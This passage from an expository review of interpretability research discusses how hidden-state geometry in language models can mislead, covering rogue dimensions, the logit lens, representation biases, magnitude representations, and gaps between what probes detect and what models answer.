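For the money "bank", the scores are 3 and −3 in both layers. The odds in favour of "loans" are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, and they reverse for the river "bank". The late states are only 11 degrees apart because both have gained a large shared component, but the difference between the senses is unchanged. Many models rescale the state before the output step, which would also shrink the second number, but larger weights learned in training can compensate.

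A few dimensions with very large values can dominate cosine similarity in the same way. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called these "rogue dimensions" in 2021. Suppose one number in a vector of 768 is always 50 and the others are 1 or −1 at random. The vectors for two unrelated words then have a cosine similarity of about 0.77, nearly all of it from the large number. If two vectors have the same values for the other 767 numbers, but the large number is 50 in one and 0 in the other, their similarity is only 0.48, lower than that of the unrelated pair.

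Subtracting the average state, or rescaling each dimension by its typical spread, reduces such distortions. Scott and colleagues used raw cosines. They argue that the distortion can't explain their result because other researchers found that states in left-to-right models crowd together most in the middle layers, where the two senses were furthest apart. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on measurements from other studies, and repeating the experiment with corrected distances would be more convincing.

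To measure how predictions change with depth, they used the logit lens, which converts each layer's state into a prediction as if the model had stopped there. They describe multiplying the state directly by the output matrix and don't mention the rescaling that these models normally apply first. This is a problem because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, and without rescaling, longer states give more extreme predictions even if the angle between them stays the same.

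Part of the apparent growth in the difference between predictions may come from the length of the states. The published average divergence for homonyms in GPT-2's late layers was 16.45. At that value, the words expected in one context would be about 14 million times less likely in the other, on a geometric average, which is implausible for a small model that has read three or four words. The patching results don't depend on the logit lens.

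The mismatch between angles and predictions may help explain a 2024 finding by Luca Capone and colleagues. Models trained to follow instructions rated the similarity of polysemous words somewhat as people did, but the ratings correlated only weakly with the distances between the models' own states. Poor clustering of word senses in the late layers is weak evidence that a model confuses the senses. Scott and colleagues suggest that search engines and other systems that compare texts by cosine similarity might do better with middle layers, though they didn't test this.

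### Equal importance, unequal variance

With ambiguous words, we don't know how important each distinction is to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by deciding in advance what a network had to compute. The network received a list of 32 zeros and ones and had to answer two yes-or-no questions. The easy one was whether a particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether four other digits included an odd number of ones.

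In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to answer two questions, one easy and one hard, perfectly on new inputs. The two answers also played the same role in the last layer before the output, where each determined one output through a simple weighted sum. Yet the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard answer only about 5 per cent.

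Variance grows with the square of distance, so the two groups of states for the hard question were about a third as far apart as those for the easy one. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clear clusters for the answers to the easy question but did not separate the answers to the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

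An intervention confirmed that the faint signal affected the model's answers. Adding or subtracting multiples of the average difference between the "yes" and "no" states for one question reversed every answer to that question. Answers to the other question stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing answers to the hard question took a smaller change, as one would expect if the network applies larger weights to a faint signal.

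Two causes explain most of the imbalance. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard question first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. Second, hard features can be computed through different intermediate steps. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A network that mixes several of these methods spreads the feature over many directions, so no single direction accounts for much of it. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard question first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

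Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent, although the network had learned both perfectly. If the same is true of word senses, which these experiments didn't test, a model could handle a rare sense correctly even though that sense explained little of the variance in its hidden states.

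In small transformers trained on artificial English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained the most variance near the output. Whether that noun was singular or plural explained much less. But networks don't always favour simple features. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and some training settings produced a slight preference for hard features.

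This affects the criterion that forms map regularly to meanings, because a regularity score would probably be much higher for the easy feature than for the hard one, even though the network's task depended equally on both. It also affects comparisons between systems. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the pattern of distances among their states, two networks that had both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones.

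### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme example of the gap between the form of a representation and what a system does with it. In a toy version that handles only addition, the owner of the numbers 7 and 12 hides them by adding a secret number to each and keeping the last two digits. If the secret numbers are 58 and 91, 7 becomes 65 and 12 becomes 03. Someone who knows neither the secrets nor the originals can add 65 and 03 to get 68. The owner then adds the two secrets to get 149, keeps the last two digits, and subtracts 49 from 68 to get 19, the sum of 7 and 12.

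Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Every step is systematic, but the encrypted values look random to anyone without the key. A measure of regularity, clustering or disentanglement would find no structure in those values, even if the system were combining parts by exact rules. Orderly hidden states therefore can't be strictly necessary for orderly computation, including compositional computation.

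The example shows only what is possible. Encryption is designed to hide structure, whereas gradient descent does not optimize for hiding it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

They don't conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy features it finds do affect the output, and networks that look alike because of them do share part of their computation. The variance a feature accounts for also affects later learning. In the 2024 experiments, a new classifier was trained on a network's hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. If both were good predictors, the classifier relied mainly on the easy one. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model therefore has reason to care which distinctions are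 prominent.

Lampinen and colleagues warn that interventions can still give an incomplete picture, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same tools that overlook faint signals. A very strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make one of several causes look like the only one. They recommend starting from the behaviour and listing as fully as possible what the system can do. Any ability that the known features can't explain is then a sign that something is missing.

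### Orderly layers with little effect

A prominent structure can also have little influence on the task. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured how language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters arrange the numbers from 1 to 1,000. How easily people can tell two quantities apart depends more on their ratio than on their difference. The models' hidden states had a matching arrangement, with 10 and 20 about as far apart as 100 and 200. In the upper half of Llama 3 8B, distances between the states correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with this logarithmic pattern and at 0.51 to 0.69 with an evenly spaced number line.

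A logarithmic arrangement of quantities in a model's internal states didn't guarantee correct comparisons. Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time on questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Durations and distances had the same kind of logarithmic arrangement, but the models compared them no better than chance. However, those questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units instead of comparing sizes.

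To test whether the arrangement of numbers affects comparisons, Cacioli found a direction in the hidden states that tracked size, shifted states along it, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. As a baseline, Cacioli also shifted states in ten random directions.

| Model | Layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5, less orderly | 4.1 times |
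| Llama 3 8B | 23, most orderly | 1.2 times |
| Mistral 7B | 13, less orderly | 2.9 times |
| Mistral 7B | 22, most orderly | 2.3 times |

In Llama, the layer with the tidiest geometry had almost no specific effect on the answers, while a layer with much less tidy geometry did have one. The difference in Mistral is slight, so the evidence for the general claim comes mostly from Llama.

The result is also exploratory. The test Cacioli had planned in advance failed because it used plain digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, so a push had little room to change the answers. Even in the new test, the effect at Llama's layer 5 was only 2.8 percentage points. For layer 23, the paper gives two figures, 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 in the text, and only the second fits the published ratio of 1.2.

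The direction is also uncertain. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can fit the sizes perfectly at every layer using many different directions. The late layers might use size through another direction or in a nonlinear way. If the push changed the states of the numbers themselves, the model might already have copied the relevant information to later words by layer 23, in which case the change came too late to affect the answer. The late arrangement could also serve another purpose, such as predicting which numbers come next in a text.

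Given these caveats, we can't conclude that the late geometry is useless. But the experiment does show that researchers can't identify the layer that drives a task by looking for the one with the tidiest geometry.

### What a model represents and what it reads out

Cacioli also tested a version of Llama without instruction training. Its internal representations of numbers were arranged at least as neatly, but it couldn't follow the instruction to compare them and scored 50 per cent. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this gap between having information and using it to answer. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text, with the same models after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants.

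One test used pairs of true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' hidden states and compared them with the models' own answers. The score, d′, measures sensitivity. It is 0 at chance, at most 4.54 on this test, and negative if the model tends to favour the wrong answer.

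| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored perfectly on every base model, but four of the six models answered poorly. Post-training largely or completely fixed the problem in those four. The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the permitted answers, "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable.

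All the statements in this set contain "not", so a probe trained on them could detect whether the city and country belong together and learn to reverse the result. This would be a simpler explanation than Laubrock's conclusion that the base models represented the truth of the statements but misread it, because the hidden states need not have combined the fact with the negation.

Another result in the study fits that explanation. Laubrock trained a probe on statements without a negation and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe was systematically wrong (−1.28 and −1.43). After the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe gave results in the right direction (0.69 and 3.05). This is a form of the cross-condition test used in brain research. The result suggests that post-training changed the format of the information as well as how the model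 used it.

In a patching experiment, Laubrock copied hidden states from the post-trained version of a model into the base version at one layer and measured how much of the post-trained version's improvement carried over. In OLMo 2, copying the states of the statement's own words at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could use a better representation when they received one. In Apertus, copying the states of the statement's words never transferred more than 23 per cent, while copying those of the few tokens after the statement transferred 96 per cent at layer 10. The division between representing and reading out therefore differs between models.

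The results on negated statements show that a model can meet the criterion of separable contexts and still tend to answer wrongly. An ordinary probe gave the base and post-trained versions of Apertus the same perfect score, although one tended to answer wrongly and the other was always right. The cross-condition test did distinguish them.

In Laubrock's other main test, models judged whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Probes separated the two well in private chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. Here post-training made the answers worse, by 0.34 on average. Saying that the models "represented" the difference means less in this case, because a classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. The models' internal states may just have carried differences in vocabulary that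 the models had no reason to connect with the question.

A training experiment gives the best evidence that the reading of a state can change while the information in it stays put. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added about 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI. In one version the labels were correct and in another they were random. These are the scores of the answers on texts of other kinds or from other sources:

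| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers for articles and summaries but made them worse for chats. The signs of AI writing differ between news and chats, and some are reversed. A probe trained to recognise AI-written news from the base model's hidden states was systematically wrong about chats, and the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the probe's. The fine-tuned model had learned to use a real distinction in its hidden states, but that distinction meant something else in chats.

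The experiment doesn't explain why the official post-training made the answers worse, since fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline. But it shows that a measure of separation can reveal little about how the model uses the information. A probe trained on the chats themselves scored 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after training with correct news labels, so the two kinds of chat remained almost as separate, yet the model's answers now tended to be wrong.
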